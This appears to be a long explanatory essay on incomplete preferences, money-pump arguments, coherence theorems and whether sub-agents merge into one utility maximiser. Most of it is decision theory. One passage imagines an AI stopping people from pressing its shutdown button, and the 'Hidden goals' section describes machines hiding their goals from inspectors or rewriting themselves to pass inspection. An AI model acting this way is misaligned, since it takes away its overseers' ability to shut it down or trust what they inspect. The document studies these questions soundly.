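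Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Markets are hard to exploit, yet economists have found that a market generally has no representative agent, a single imaginary trader whose utility function would explain all of the market's behavior. The hidden state in this example is the distribution of wealth among traders.

Suppose a small market consists of a bold investor who keeps most of her money in shares and a cautious one who keeps most of his in bonds. The share price rises from $10 to $20, she buys shares from him, and the price falls back to $10. She is now poorer and he is richer, so together they will buy fewer shares from an outsider at $10 than they would have before, even though their total wealth is the same. Neither will give the other money to restore the old distribution, so the market has a preference gap between the two distributions. It behaves like a committee whose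 members hold vetoes, since a trade goes through only if nobody involved objects.

Splitting states requires the same care as treating "A in spring" and "A in autumn" as different contracts. Wentworth accepts that a system has no true cycle if it goes round once, detects this and never does it again, because its memory is different the second time. By that standard, Mr. S. would have consistent preferences if he paid the dean $60 once and then learned his lesson, even though he would still be $60 poorer. The market is a better example because its hidden state is who owns what, which we can check and the investors care about.

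### Committees that choose between gambles

Wentworth's construction covers only outcomes that are certain. He conjectured that if a system wastes nothing under uncertainty, we can represent it as a committee whose members each maximise expected utility, the average utility of a gamble's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Economists had already solved part of this problem.

Robert Aumann's *Utility theory without the completeness axiom* (1962) dropped the requirement that an agent be able to compare every pair of gambles, which he thought was perhaps the most questionable of the usual axioms. He showed that, under fairly mild conditions, there is still a utility function that gives one gamble a higher expected value than another whenever the agent prefers it. But a gamble can also have a higher expected value without being preferred, as with the numbers 1 to 4 for the pizzas.

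Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok recovered the missing information in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004) by using a set of utility functions, U. In their representation, an agent ranks gamble p at least as high as gamble q if and only if

E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U,

where E[u(p)] is the expected utility of p according to u. This is a veto committee for gambles. For instance, an even chance of a pepperoni or a mushroom pizza is worth (½, ½), so the committee will accept it in exchange for a plain pizza but not for a pepperoni pizza.

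Everyone on that committee agrees about the probabilities. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* starts from axioms that derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. Without completeness, these axioms give a set of expected utilities in which the value of a prize may depend on the state of the world. Representing each member by one probability distribution and one utility function requires a stronger axiom. The members can then disagree about both what is likely and what is good.

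These results assume that the agent obeys the other axioms. They do not show that an agent must be such a committee to avoid waste, which was the harder part of Wentworth's conjecture.

### What gaps can cost

An agent with gaps in its preferences can lose money if it treats those gaps as permission to swap. Suppose it has a pepperoni pizza (A). A trader offers to swap it for a mushroom pizza (B), and then offers to swap that for a pepperoni pizza if the agent pays a $1 fee (A−).

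| Outcome | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| B: mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| A−: pepperoni, $1 poorer | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The agent has a gap between A and B and another between B and A−. If it accepts any trade that it doesn't actively dislike, it will accept both and end up with its original pizza and a dollar less, which is worse for both members. If it flips a coin each time, it has a one-in-four chance of the same result.

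A veto committee avoids this outcome without any member having to remember anything or look ahead. The pepperoni member blocks the first trade, and if the committee had started with B, the mushroom member would have blocked the second.

The vetoes that keep the committee safe also make it miss some gains. Suppose the second offer is changed so that the trader pays the dollar, and the result is called A+. Both members prefer A+ (1.1, 0.1) to A (1, 0), and the committee can get it by accepting B and then trading B for A+. But once the committee has B, the mushroom member will veto the second trade, which would reduce its utility from 1 to 0.1. The pepperoni member foresees this and vetoes the first trade, so they are left with A, although both would prefer A+. They could reach A+ if the mushroom member could make a binding promise not to use its veto.

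Keeping what one has is also no help to someone who has nothing yet, such as a graduate with offers of A and C and no current job. Sometimes she can delay. *Confidence in preferences* (2019) develops a theory in which an agent needs more confidence in its preferences for more important decisions, and defers when it has too little. Deferring may be sensible for the graduate at first, but when the offers are about to expire she will have to pick one without preferring it.

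### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

The trader's two offers don't show that gaps are irrational, because an agent with gaps is free to refuse either one. Gustafsson calls this kind of scheme non-forcing. It is also a poor way to make money, since the agent may stop at B and leave the trader with A. Gustafsson therefore builds a pump that forces an agent with gaps to pay, provided the agent also follows a rule of caution.

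Under the rule, the agent should take an option now rather than wait for a later choice if that choice might leave it with something worse and could not leave it with anything it prefers. Suppose the agent has A and will receive up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series. A−− is a pepperoni pizza and $2 less, and B− is a mushroom pizza and $1 less.

| Offer | Result if it accepts | Result if it refuses | Its choice |
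| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth | B− | A | Either |
| Third | B | A or B− | Accept |
| Second | A−− | B | Either |
| First | A− | A−− or B | Accept |

At the fourth offer, the agent has a gap between A and B−, so it might choose either. At the third offer, it therefore takes B, because refusing could leave it with B−, which is worse than B, and could not get it anything it prefers to B. At the second offer, it has a gap between A−− and B, so it might again choose either. At the first offer, it takes A−, because refusing might leave it with A−−, which is worse than A−, and would otherwise lead to B, which it doesn't prefer to A−. So it pays $1 at the first offer for a pizza that it could have kept for free by refusing four times.

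The argument depends on the rule of caution, which Gustafsson derives from the simpler case in which an agent gives up A for B and then B for A−. That pair of choices is irrational, so at least one of the choices must be. The second isn't, because the agent has no preference between B and A−, and by decision-tree separability it should ignore A, which is no longer available. So the first choice must be irrational. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will do later. Giving up A for B is therefore irrational even if the agent would then have kept B.

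The last step is hard to accept if the agent knows that she would keep B. She gives up one pizza for another that she likes no less, and has no intention of taking the worse deal. Gustafsson replies that the derivation assumes nothing about what she believes. He admits that the derivation would fail if rationality required her to stick to her way of breaking ties, but such a requirement would violate separability.

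A veto committee that simply keeps what it has will refuse all four offers, because two are worse for both members and the pepperoni member vetoes the other two, B and B−. The committee's rule requires it to keep A at the last step, although Gustafsson could say that nothing in its preferences does. If the committee reliably follows that rule, it has no reason to be cautious.

### Theorems about coherence

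In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the results that people cite as "coherence theorems" and found that none of them proves that an agent will follow dominated strategies unless its behaviour maximises expected utility. Many predictions about advanced AI rely on the claim that these theorems prove this.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
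| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | An agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms | It concerns axioms, not losses |
| Savage's theorem, the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | Similar results from other axioms | They also don't concern losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Certain bets guarantee an agent a loss if its degrees of belief break the rules of probability | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
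| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | It also restricts only beliefs |
| Complete class theorem | No policy dominates a given policy if and only if that policy maximises expected utility for some suitable probabilities | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The four axioms in the first row are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing the same third gamble into two others doesn't change which of the two the agent prefers. Continuity rules out an outcome so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

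Money-pump arguments concern losses, but they depend on assumptions such as separability, so they aren't theorems about all agents. Thornley also traced part of the confusion to a 2007 paper in which Steve Omohundro overlooked completeness and so treated preferences without cycles as if they ranked every pair of options.

In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader called the title straightforwardly wrong and wanted a stronger case against completeness. Others said that a coherence theorem need only connect some kind of waste with some kind of inconsistency. Thornley replied that the question of interest was whether sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms. What counts as a coherence theorem matters little to that question, since a theorem that assumes completeness can't give a reason to expect it. Some philosophers doubt that even ideally rational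 people need to have complete preferences. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) calls the completeness axiom "normatively dubious".

Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms also rely on completeness. This helps Mr. S. little, because Gustafsson's argument against cycles does not rely on completeness, so even an agent that keeps gaps in its preferences must avoid cycles.

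### Never choosing something worse than what one turned down

Thornley proposed that an agent with gaps in its preferences could protect itself by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it would refuse A−, because A− is worse than A.

The rule also protects the agent against Gustafsson's four offers. If the agent refuses A−, it can't take A−− at the second offer. It may take B at the third. If it refuses B, it can't take B− at the fourth, so it keeps A. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A or B and never to a loss, so the agent no longer has any reason to pay.

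*There are no coherence theorems* includes a proof that the rule never makes an agent choose against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it knows the offers in advance and uses backward induction. Suppose that the agent turns down X in order to reach a choice between Y and Z. With foresight, it would do this only if at least one of the two was no worse than X. Now suppose that the rule forbids Y and the agent has to take Z, although it prefers Y to Z. The rule forbids Y only if X ≻ Y, and so

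X ≻ Y ≻ Z.

Y is worse than X and, by transitivity, so is Z. The agent would therefore never have turned X down.

The proof fails for Mr. S. because his strict preferences aren't transitive. In the upfront money pump, the rule would forbid C once he had turned down B, so he would have to keep A even though he prefers C, as a resolute chooser does. For an agent whose preferences have gaps but no cycles, the rule only decides between options when the agent prefers neither.

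### Petersen's theorem

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalises this defence and requires more than protection from traders. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss its preferences would have let it avoid, and never passes up a sure gain. The veto committee that was stuck with A when it could have reached A+ is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

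Petersen's agent chooses between whole plans using a rule he calls Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent discards any plan that is worse than another plan still open to it, and any plan it considers equal to a discarded one. It then picks any remaining plan that was not worse than any alternative at an earlier step.

If the agent can trade A for B and then B for A+, it discards the plan of keeping A, because A+ is better. It trades A for B and may then keep B or continue to A+. If the second offer is A− instead, B and A− are each acceptable on their own, but the agent keeps B because A− is worse than the A it started with. It needs no binding promises, because it is one agent choosing between plans, with no members who can each block a step.

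Petersen proved that an agent following this rule is both unexploitable and opportunistic if its preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, even if they are not fully transitive. The result holds for any number of offers, whether the agent knows what will happen or is uncertain. Under uncertainty, the chance of each event must not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, unless the agent uses backward induction. He also showed that backward induction can fail without the extra check on earlier alternatives.

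### Memory and separability

An agent needs a memory to follow Thornley's or Petersen's rule. If it has B and has forgotten that it once had A, it may well accept A−. But if its preferences are transitive, it can forget any option it turned down that is worse than another it turned down. For example, if it has turned down a pepperoni pizza with $1 and another with $2, it can forget the one with $1, because anything worse than that is also worse than the one with $2.

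This memory is the kind of hidden state that Wentworth described. Two agents offered the same choice between B and A− may behave differently because only one of them has turned down A. An agent with a single utility function doesn't need this record, so it may be simpler to build. This may be a reason to expect machines to have complete preferences, separate from the threat of a money pump.

Separability also implies that a past refusal can't make a later choice irrational. Gustafsson raises this objection against the mildest version of resolute choice, which resembles Thornley's rule. In Gustafsson's four-offer pump, an agent might have planned to keep A. At the last offer, it remembers that it rejected B− only because B was better. B is no longer available, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in abandoning the plan and taking B−.

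He may be right that the agent could take B− without violating any requirement of rationality, but it doesn't follow that the agent will take it. Thornley wants to predict what advanced machines will do, not judge when they would be at fault. If a machine always breaks ties by his rule, as it has good reason to, a trader can't take its money, even if breaking them another way would have been equally rational.

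### Whether the gap survives

A harder objection, which Petersen calls the trammelling concern, is that these rules protect an agent by making it act as if its preferences were complete. This may happen if its past choices rule out more and more future ones.

He replies with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but that doesn't mean it preferred that one. If we put it back at the start, it might go the other way. Similarly, an agent offered A, A+ and B can pick A+ one day and B the next, and no fixed strict preference between A+ and B would explain both choices.

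The gap can partly close if the agent faces choices it did not foresee. Suppose it gives up A+ for B, expecting no further offers, and a trader then offers it A. It must refuse, because A is worse than A+, which it gave up. It now acts as if it preferred B to A, but if a trader later offers A+, it is still free to accept or refuse.

Petersen proved that the rule can never close every gap in this way if the options fall into separate classes, where each option is comparable to every other option in its class and to none outside it. The agent can always still choose freely between the best options of the different classes.

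This condition is stricter than it sounds. The pizza committee doesn't meet it, because $10 makes up for losing the pepperoni. Pepperoni is comparable to pepperoni with $11 less, which is comparable to mushroom because it is worse for both members, but pepperoni and mushroom are not comparable. Most gaps in human preferences are probably like this, since a large enough sum would settle them. A weaker result from Petersen still applies. If preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, the agent can still choose freely between options it can't compare, provided that no option at all is better than any of them.

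In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the rule closes the gaps in the agent's preferences at the beginning, because once the agent picks a plan, it acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen answered that the agent was free to choose any of several plans at the start, and that this freedom is what it means to have a gap.

They disagreed partly because they had in mind a practical use for gaps. Thornley had proposed designing AI systems with a gap between being shut down at one time and at another, so that they would never give anything up to hasten or delay shutdown. Wentworth feared that a system following Petersen's rule might settle on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then stop people from pressing it. Petersen pointed out that Thornley's proposal places further conditions on the system to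 prevent this, but he had not yet worked out formally how his own rule would combine with them.

Petersen's answer seems right as an account of preferences. The mule has a gap even while walking towards the hay. But a person who has to deal with the agent after it has chosen may care only about what it does next. A single run of its behaviour may also look the same whether or not it has gaps. To find a gap, one would have to return the agent to the start, improve one option slightly and see whether it still sometimes chose the other.

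Wentworth also raised the worry that a committee's members might trade with each other before the first offer arrives. Each would give up its veto in some cases in return for concessions in others, and together they would close the gap in the committee's preferences.

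## Whether sub-agents would merge into a single agent

A veto committee avoids sure losses, but it passes up gains that all its members would welcome. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that capable members wouldn't accept this for long and would bargain until the committee behaved like a single agent with one utility function. He made the case to Wentworth in conversation and later published a stylised version as a dialogue.

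Wentworth's example in the dialogue is a market with two traders. In one deal, Alice would give up a pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms. In another, Alice would gain three peppers and Bob would give up two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first deal and Bob refuses the second, so the market turns down both. Soares replied that sensible traders would accept both. Alice would then have two more peppers and Bob would be no worse off, and if she gave him one, each would have gained a pepper.

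That solution needs a trade on the side. Soares added a case in which Alice and Bob can't make one. An outsider will offer either $1,000,000 to Alice at a cost of $1 to Bob, or $1,000,000 to Bob at a cost of $1 to Alice, with an even chance of each. If they wait to see the offer, the one who would lose $1 will veto it. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each gains almost $500,000 on average.

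### A contract about pizza

Wentworth changed his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) works through Soares's argument using a committee of two, John and David, who have to share a pizza. Both like plain cheese least and sausage best, but they disagree about the order of the pizzas in between.

| Pizza | Value to David | Value to John |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
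| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. The committee therefore can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Suppose that on a quarter of evenings they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers to swap it for anchovy. On the other three quarters they have anchovy and someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they eat whatever they started with. David can expect ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3 = 2.5, and John can expect ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 1 = 1.25.

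John and David could agree to accept every trade. John would do much better, but David would fall to 2.25 because the trade he dislikes comes up three times as often as the trade he likes, so David won't sign. John also won't sign a contract that lifts only his own veto, because he would then get anchovy every night, which is worth 1 to him.

The solution is to randomise. John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability one third.

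| Policy | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep both vetoes | ¼ | ¾ | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Accept every trade | 0 | ¼ | ¾ | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Accept anchovy always, pepperoni with probability ⅓ | 0 | ¾ | ¼ | 2.75 | 1.5 |

Under the last policy they get anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom. Both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so each gains 0.25.

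Other probabilities besides one third would also work. If David gives up his veto with probability q, he can expect 3 − 0.75q and John can expect 1 + 1.5q. Both do better than with vetoes if q is between 1/6 and 2/3. No contract without a random element would satisfy both, because q = 0 is too low for John and q = 1 is too high for David. One third is special because a mediator could recommend it knowing only how often each trade comes up and how each man ranks the pizzas, not how strongly they feel. David would prefer a lower probability and John a higher one, so they still have something to bargain over.

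### From one contract to one utility function

The same method works for any committee that prefers some option B to A but has no preference between a third option, C, and either of them. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences strongly incomplete. In the example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. Suppose the committee accepts trades from A to C with probability p and trades from C to B with probability q. Raising p makes C more frequent, and raising q makes it less frequent. If setting both to 1 makes C less frequent than before, the committee can keep p at 1 and lower q until C is as frequent as it was. If it makes C more frequent, the committee can lower p instead. Either way, the contract moves some probability from A to B and changes nothing else.

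If the preferences contain no such trio, the committee already has a kind of utility function. Two options are level if the committee has no preference between them. If X is level with Y, and Y is level with Z, then X must be level with Z, because otherwise the three would form such a trio. So the options fall into groups of level options, and we can number the groups from worst to best. A committee that signs every contract that benefits all its members will therefore stop only when its choices fit such a numbering.

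This treats a gap as indifference, but the two can differ. Suppose John and David draw lots and David keeps his veto. The committee still won't exchange anchovy for pepperoni, or pepperoni for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell count this as indifference with a small margin that a trader must pay to overcome. But David will still veto the pepperoni pizza if someone adds a cent to it. The committee now prefers pepperoni and a cent to pepperoni alone, but has no preference between anchovy and either of them, so John and David have another trio and need another contract.

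Thornley thinks an agent can keep the gaps in its preferences without wasting anything. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, he replied that the argument works only against a short-sighted veto rule. An agent that foresees both trades can accept anchovy in order to get pepperoni, without a contract. An agent that foresees neither won't know it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

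This is a good reply for a single agent with gaps in its preferences, and it greatly narrows Soares's conclusion. It helps less with a committee whose members can block each other. However far ahead John looks, he will see that David would veto the second trade, so he has no reason to allow the first. The case for merging therefore applies to actual sub-agents, with their own goals and powers, and much less to an agent that only behaves *as if* it had sub-agents.

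### What the contract takes for granted

John and David have to agree about how often each trade will come up. If David mistakenly thought that offers of pepperoni were very rare, and John mistakenly thought the same about offers of anchovy, each would expect to give up little and would readily sign. If they mistakenly thought these offers were common, there might be no probability that both found acceptable. Wentworth and Lorell concede this, but they point out that people with different beliefs can also make bets or sell each other insurance, which might make a deal possible.

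Wentworth and Lorell's model also makes the members short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign contracts, which they call "inconsistent myopia". John never accepts a worse pizza in a trade in the hope of exchanging it for a better one, yet he signs a contract entirely for the sake of future pizzas. This makes sense if something else does the planning. A designer might set a short-sighted machine's preferences in advance, and evolution or a training process might do something similar without anyone intending it.

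Otherwise the members should value each pizza partly for what they might get in trade for it. If the neighbourhood is full of vegetarians who will give sausage for mushroom, mushroom is worth having even to someone who hates it, but its value falls as the vegetarians go home. The contract then has to be a policy for which trades to accept at each time, given what the members have learned. This is much harder to write than a ranking of five pizzas.

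The contract must bind, too. John and David draw lots once, when they sign, and then live with the result.

| Result of the draw | Chance | David expects | John expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both give up their vetoes | ⅓ | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| Only John gives up his veto | ⅔ | 3 | 1 |

Before the draw, David and John both expect to gain. Afterwards, one of them is always worse off than he was with vetoes, when David could expect 2.5 and John 1.25. That man would like his veto back, and if he can take it back, the other should have foreseen this and refused to sign.

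Some gaps may be worth keeping for their own sake. One reader of a related post imagined a man who is about to have children and considers all the children he might have equally good. Someone offers him a pill that would make him willing, years later, to trade his child for a different possible child plus half a cent. The argument from unclaimed gains implies that he should take the pill, since he has no preference among the children now. Nearly everyone would refuse it. He knows that he will come to love the child he has, and he doesn't see that attachment as a fault to be fixed in advance. The contract argument assumes that the members care only about which option they end up with, not how they got there.

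### Harsanyi's theorem

If John and David do merge, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 shows what form the merged agent's utility function must take. The theorem assumes that the group and each of its members maximise expected utility. It also assumes a principle that *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls ex-ante Pareto: if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. ("Ex ante" means before anyone knows how things will turn out.) The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, apart from a constant that doesn't affect its choices.

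For example, the saver and the spender each value a unit in their favoured account at 1 and a unit in the other at 0.5. With equal weights, the merged agent values a unit in either account at 1.5, so it never moves any money, because every transfer costs a fee. If the saver has twice the weight of the spender, a unit in savings is worth 2.5 and a unit in the current account is worth 2. A transfer into savings then gains 2.5 − 1.1 × 2 = 0.3, so the agent moves everything into savings and leaves it there. With either weighting, the woman's budget lasts past midnight.

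We can find the weights behind the pizza contract as well. As David's probability of giving up his veto rises, he loses half as much as John gains, so the merged agent must count David's utility twice as heavily as John's. Mushroom then scores 2 × 1 + 2 = 4, pepperoni scores 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, and anchovy scores 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Pepperoni and anchovy tie, so the agent can accept the exchange a third of the time without acting against its utility function. But its utility function doesn't favor accepting a third of the time over always accepting. If a trader adds a cent to every pepperoni pizza and the agent values money at all, it will take every one. David will then get roughly 2.25, less than he had with his veto.

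Harsanyi's theorem doesn't show that a group will merge, because it assumes that the group already maximises expected utility. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) start from a weaker assumption. They imagine several parties who build a machine to act for them all and want its policy to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another.

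If the parties share the same beliefs, every such policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. We can plot each policy as a point, with one party's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. The machine can toss a coin between any two policies, which gives a point on the straight line between them, so the points fill a region with no dents in its edge. Through any point on the upper right edge, we can therefore draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

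### When the parties disagree about the facts

The result is different if the parties have different beliefs. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half a cake and 0 from no cake. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

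If the robot always splits the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

No fixed weights can produce that policy. If Alice's share of the total weight is above 2/3, the robot always gives her the cake. If her share is below 1/3, the robot always gives the cake to Bob, and if her share is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits it. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, but no way of choosing between them gives both parties 27.

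The weights have to change with what the robot sees. Critch and Russell proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal only if the robot multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that the party gave in advance to what the robot has observed:

current weight of party i = wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations).

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, her weight is multiplied by 0.9 and his by 0.1. Her weight is now nine times his, so the robot gives her the cake. Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which the parties share the same beliefs, so every observation multiplies all the weights by the same number and their proportions never change.

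The robot still acts like a single agent, though an unusual one. It behaves as if it were unsure whether Alice's or Bob's picture of the world is correct, and wanted whatever Alice wants if hers is correct and whatever Bob wants if his is. It therefore treats evidence for Alice's picture as evidence that it should serve Alice.

A party with poor forecasts can lose almost all its influence in this way. If Alice and Bob each apply their earlier predictions independently to three cakes, and all three turn out red, Alice's weight will be 729 times Bob's. Bob agreed to this because he was confident he would benefit. If a gloomy sub-agent and a hopeful one in the same mind merged like this, the gloomy one would have very little influence after a run of good luck.

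The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. This is a strong assumption, since Bob might reasonably become less sure that the cake is green when he learns how sure Alice is that it is red. Critch and Russell also warn that the parties must remain willing to uphold the contract after its bets have been settled. Once Bob has seen that the cake is red, for example, he would much rather have half of it than none.

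### Dividing a cake between linear tastes

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to work independently on the theory of agents, objected in 2025 that weighted sums are too inflexible for a merger that its members could trust. He also used two people and a cake, but his Alice and Bob value cake linearly, so that half a cake is worth exactly half as much as a whole one. If Alice gets a share x of the cake and her weight is w, the merged agent's utility is

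wx + (1 − w)(1 − x) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)x.

The agent gives the whole cake to Alice if w is more than ½ and to Bob if w is less than ½. If w is exactly ½, x drops out of the formula, so the agent is indifferent to how it divides the cake. Even a tiny incentive could then lead it to give Bob everything, just as one cent could change its choice between pepperoni and anchovy.

Alice and Bob could toss a coin to decide whose agent to build. Ngo points out that a merged agent that preferred the toss would not be maximising expected utility, because an expected utility maximiser can't rank a gamble between two options above both of them. It may prefer a gamble between nothing and two cakes to one certain cake, but not to two certain cakes. Even if Alice and Bob toss the coin before they merge, the loser gets nothing from the deal and so has a strong reason to break it.

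The sub-agents might want the merged agent to value fairness between them. But fairness would be a new value, and a weighted sum of the sub-agents' values contains only the values they already had. Ngo draws on Scott Garrabrant, who rejects the independence axiom because he thinks rational agents should be able to lock in a value such as fairness by prior agreement. An agent violates that axiom if, for example, it is indifferent between giving a cake to Alice and giving it to Bob but prefers a fair coin toss to either.

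Several readers of Ngo's essay thought he had underestimated weighted sums. One pointed out that people who really value cake linearly don't mind gambling, so Alice would trade a guaranteed half of a cake for a slightly better than even chance of the whole. She and Bob could bargain before they knew which of them would be easier to supply, and then build an agent that gave all the cake to that person.

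Suppose Alice and Bob share enough money for 12 cakes at the lower price, and there is an even chance that Alice's cakes will cost twice as much as Bob's or that his will cost twice as much as hers. If they divide the money equally, each will get six cakes or three, an average of 4.5. If the agent spends all the money on whoever's cakes are cheaper, each will get 12 cakes or none, an average of six. The agent seemed useless because it was indifferent between Alice and Bob, but it is now the best one they could build, because the difference in price determines whose cakes it buys.

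The same reader added that if each extra slice is worth less to Alice and Bob than the one before, maximizing the weighted sum will usually mean splitting the cake anyway. In Critch and Russell's example, with equal weights, two halves are worth 20 + 20 = 40, while a whole cake for one person is worth 30.

Ngo accepted these points but thought the solution fails as soon as the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. When Alice's cakes turn out to be the expensive ones, she gets nothing and would like to back out. In idealised theory this is a minor problem that a binding contract solves. Ngo thought it suggested that the theory omits something important, because an agent that maximises a weighted sum has no separate mechanism to protect either of the people who built it.

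Another reader argued from the Pareto frontier, the edge of the region in Critch and Russell's picture. If a merger left Alice and Bob inside the edge, another would be better for both, so they should want to reach the edge, and the agents that reach it are those that maximise a weighted sum. Alice and Bob need to toss a coin only where the edge is straight, as it is for a single cake and linear tastes. With more complicated preferences the edge will usually be curved, and they can choose a point on it directly.

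This is geometrically correct, and it answers the complaint that a merged agent must favour one party completely. Ngo's reply concerned how the parties would reach the frontier. He compared a merger to a marriage in which each partner makes some of the decisions. If they can't always confer, some of their choices will clash, and they will fall short of the frontier. They could reach it by letting one partner decide everything while taking full account of the other's wishes. But the other would be foolish to agree, because a partner with complete control has little reason to keep considering anyone else's wishes. Countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for much the same reason.

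### Hidden goals

A third reader proposed a way around the problem of trust, which he credited to Tim Freeman. Two machines could jointly supervise the construction of a successor. Each would check that the successor ran the program they had agreed on, then hand over its resources and shut down, so neither could break the deal afterward.

Ngo replied that this would work only for machines whose programs contain explicit utility functions that one can read and combine. If A is a neural network that nobody can interpret, B can watch every step of the construction and still not know what goals the successor will have.

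Even if sub-agents can read each other's goals, inspection can reward a sub-agent for acquiring a more demanding utility function. Suppose A demands extra cake, claiming that it gets very angry without it. This may be a bluff at first, but if B insists on inspecting A's program, A might benefit from rewriting itself so that it really does get angry and passes the inspection.

The reader suggested that the machines could instead look for each other's original goals in records of how their makers had trained them, and that a very intelligent machine could probably guess another's goals anyway. Ngo doubted this, because a more intelligent machine may be better at detecting deception, but an equally intelligent partner will also be better at deceiving it. Training records would not be enough either, because it is hard to tell a machine that has sincerely changed from one that has learned to hide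 what it wants. Finally, the reader suggested that machines might develop ways to open themselves to inspection if the other side did the same. They would have a reason to develop this ability because it would get them better deals, but nobody in the exchange described how it would work.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem concerns a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them. If it is uncertain whether both could gain from trading, no voluntary scheme without an outside subsidy can guarantee that they trade whenever both could gain. One reader of *Why Not Subagents?* cited the theorem as a reason to doubt that sub-agents can always reach complete preferences through contracts, and added that contracts may take too much effort to write.

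### Systems that could merge

A merger is most feasible when the sub-agents' goals are explicit, their beliefs are shared or openly known, and they cannot take back their concessions. A computer program with two written utility functions and one controller easily meets these conditions. Its designer can add the functions together, and the merger doesn't depend on trust because neither part can withdraw. Ngo doubts that such machines will be able to compete with neural networks, whose goals are much harder to read.

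Ngo notes that companies have something like an explicit goal, shareholder value, and that they merge quite often. He suggests that royal marriages could unite countries, such as those that became Spain, because the marriages replaced the confused interests of a whole country with the simpler interests of its rulers. In his view, having legible goals matters more for merging than having goals that form a utility function.

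Financial markets are a harder case because they have enforceable contracts and many clever people looking for unclaimed gains, yet most economists deny that a market behaves like one agent with one utility function. If the traders could all gain from a contract that completed their preferences, a third party could arrange it and keep a share of the proceeds, so Wentworth and Lorell ask, "why aren't you rich yet?" Either someone could still profit by designing such a contract, or the costs and private information that the model leaves out are large enough to cancel the gains.

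The parts of an animal depend on each other for survival more than the participants in a market do, so evolution favours cooperation between them. But that cooperation doesn't have to take the form of contracts. In Soares's dialogue, Wentworth remarks that no argument will persuade the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading energy on the side. Soares agrees that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses, but his claim is about agents intelligent enough to notice the gains and determined enough to find a way to get them.

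A person with conflicting goals can see the gains from a bargain between them but may have trouble enforcing it. A woman who wants both to save and to spend, for example, can't hold herself to a budget, but she could ask her bank to enforce one by locking her savings account for a year. A man who works this weekend out of duty and plans to rest the next would have a harder time finding someone to enforce that bargain.

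## The mind as a set of bargaining parts

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people can enforce bargains with themselves, such as working this weekend and resting the next, because they treat each broken promise as a sign that they will break the next one too. In his theory and several others, conflict is normal in the mind, and the mind's parts reach decisions without merging. *Précis of Breakdown of Will* (Ainslie, 2005) contrasts his view with conventional theories, in which a governing faculty such as the ego evaluates future choices consistently over time.

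### How a near reward reverses a preference

People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Economists call this discounting and often assume that it is exponential, so that every extra hour of waiting removes the same proportion of the reward's value. Ainslie thinks it is hyperbolic, which means that value falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. A simple formula for this is

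V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is what the reward is worth when it arrives, D is the delay, and k measures the person's impatience.

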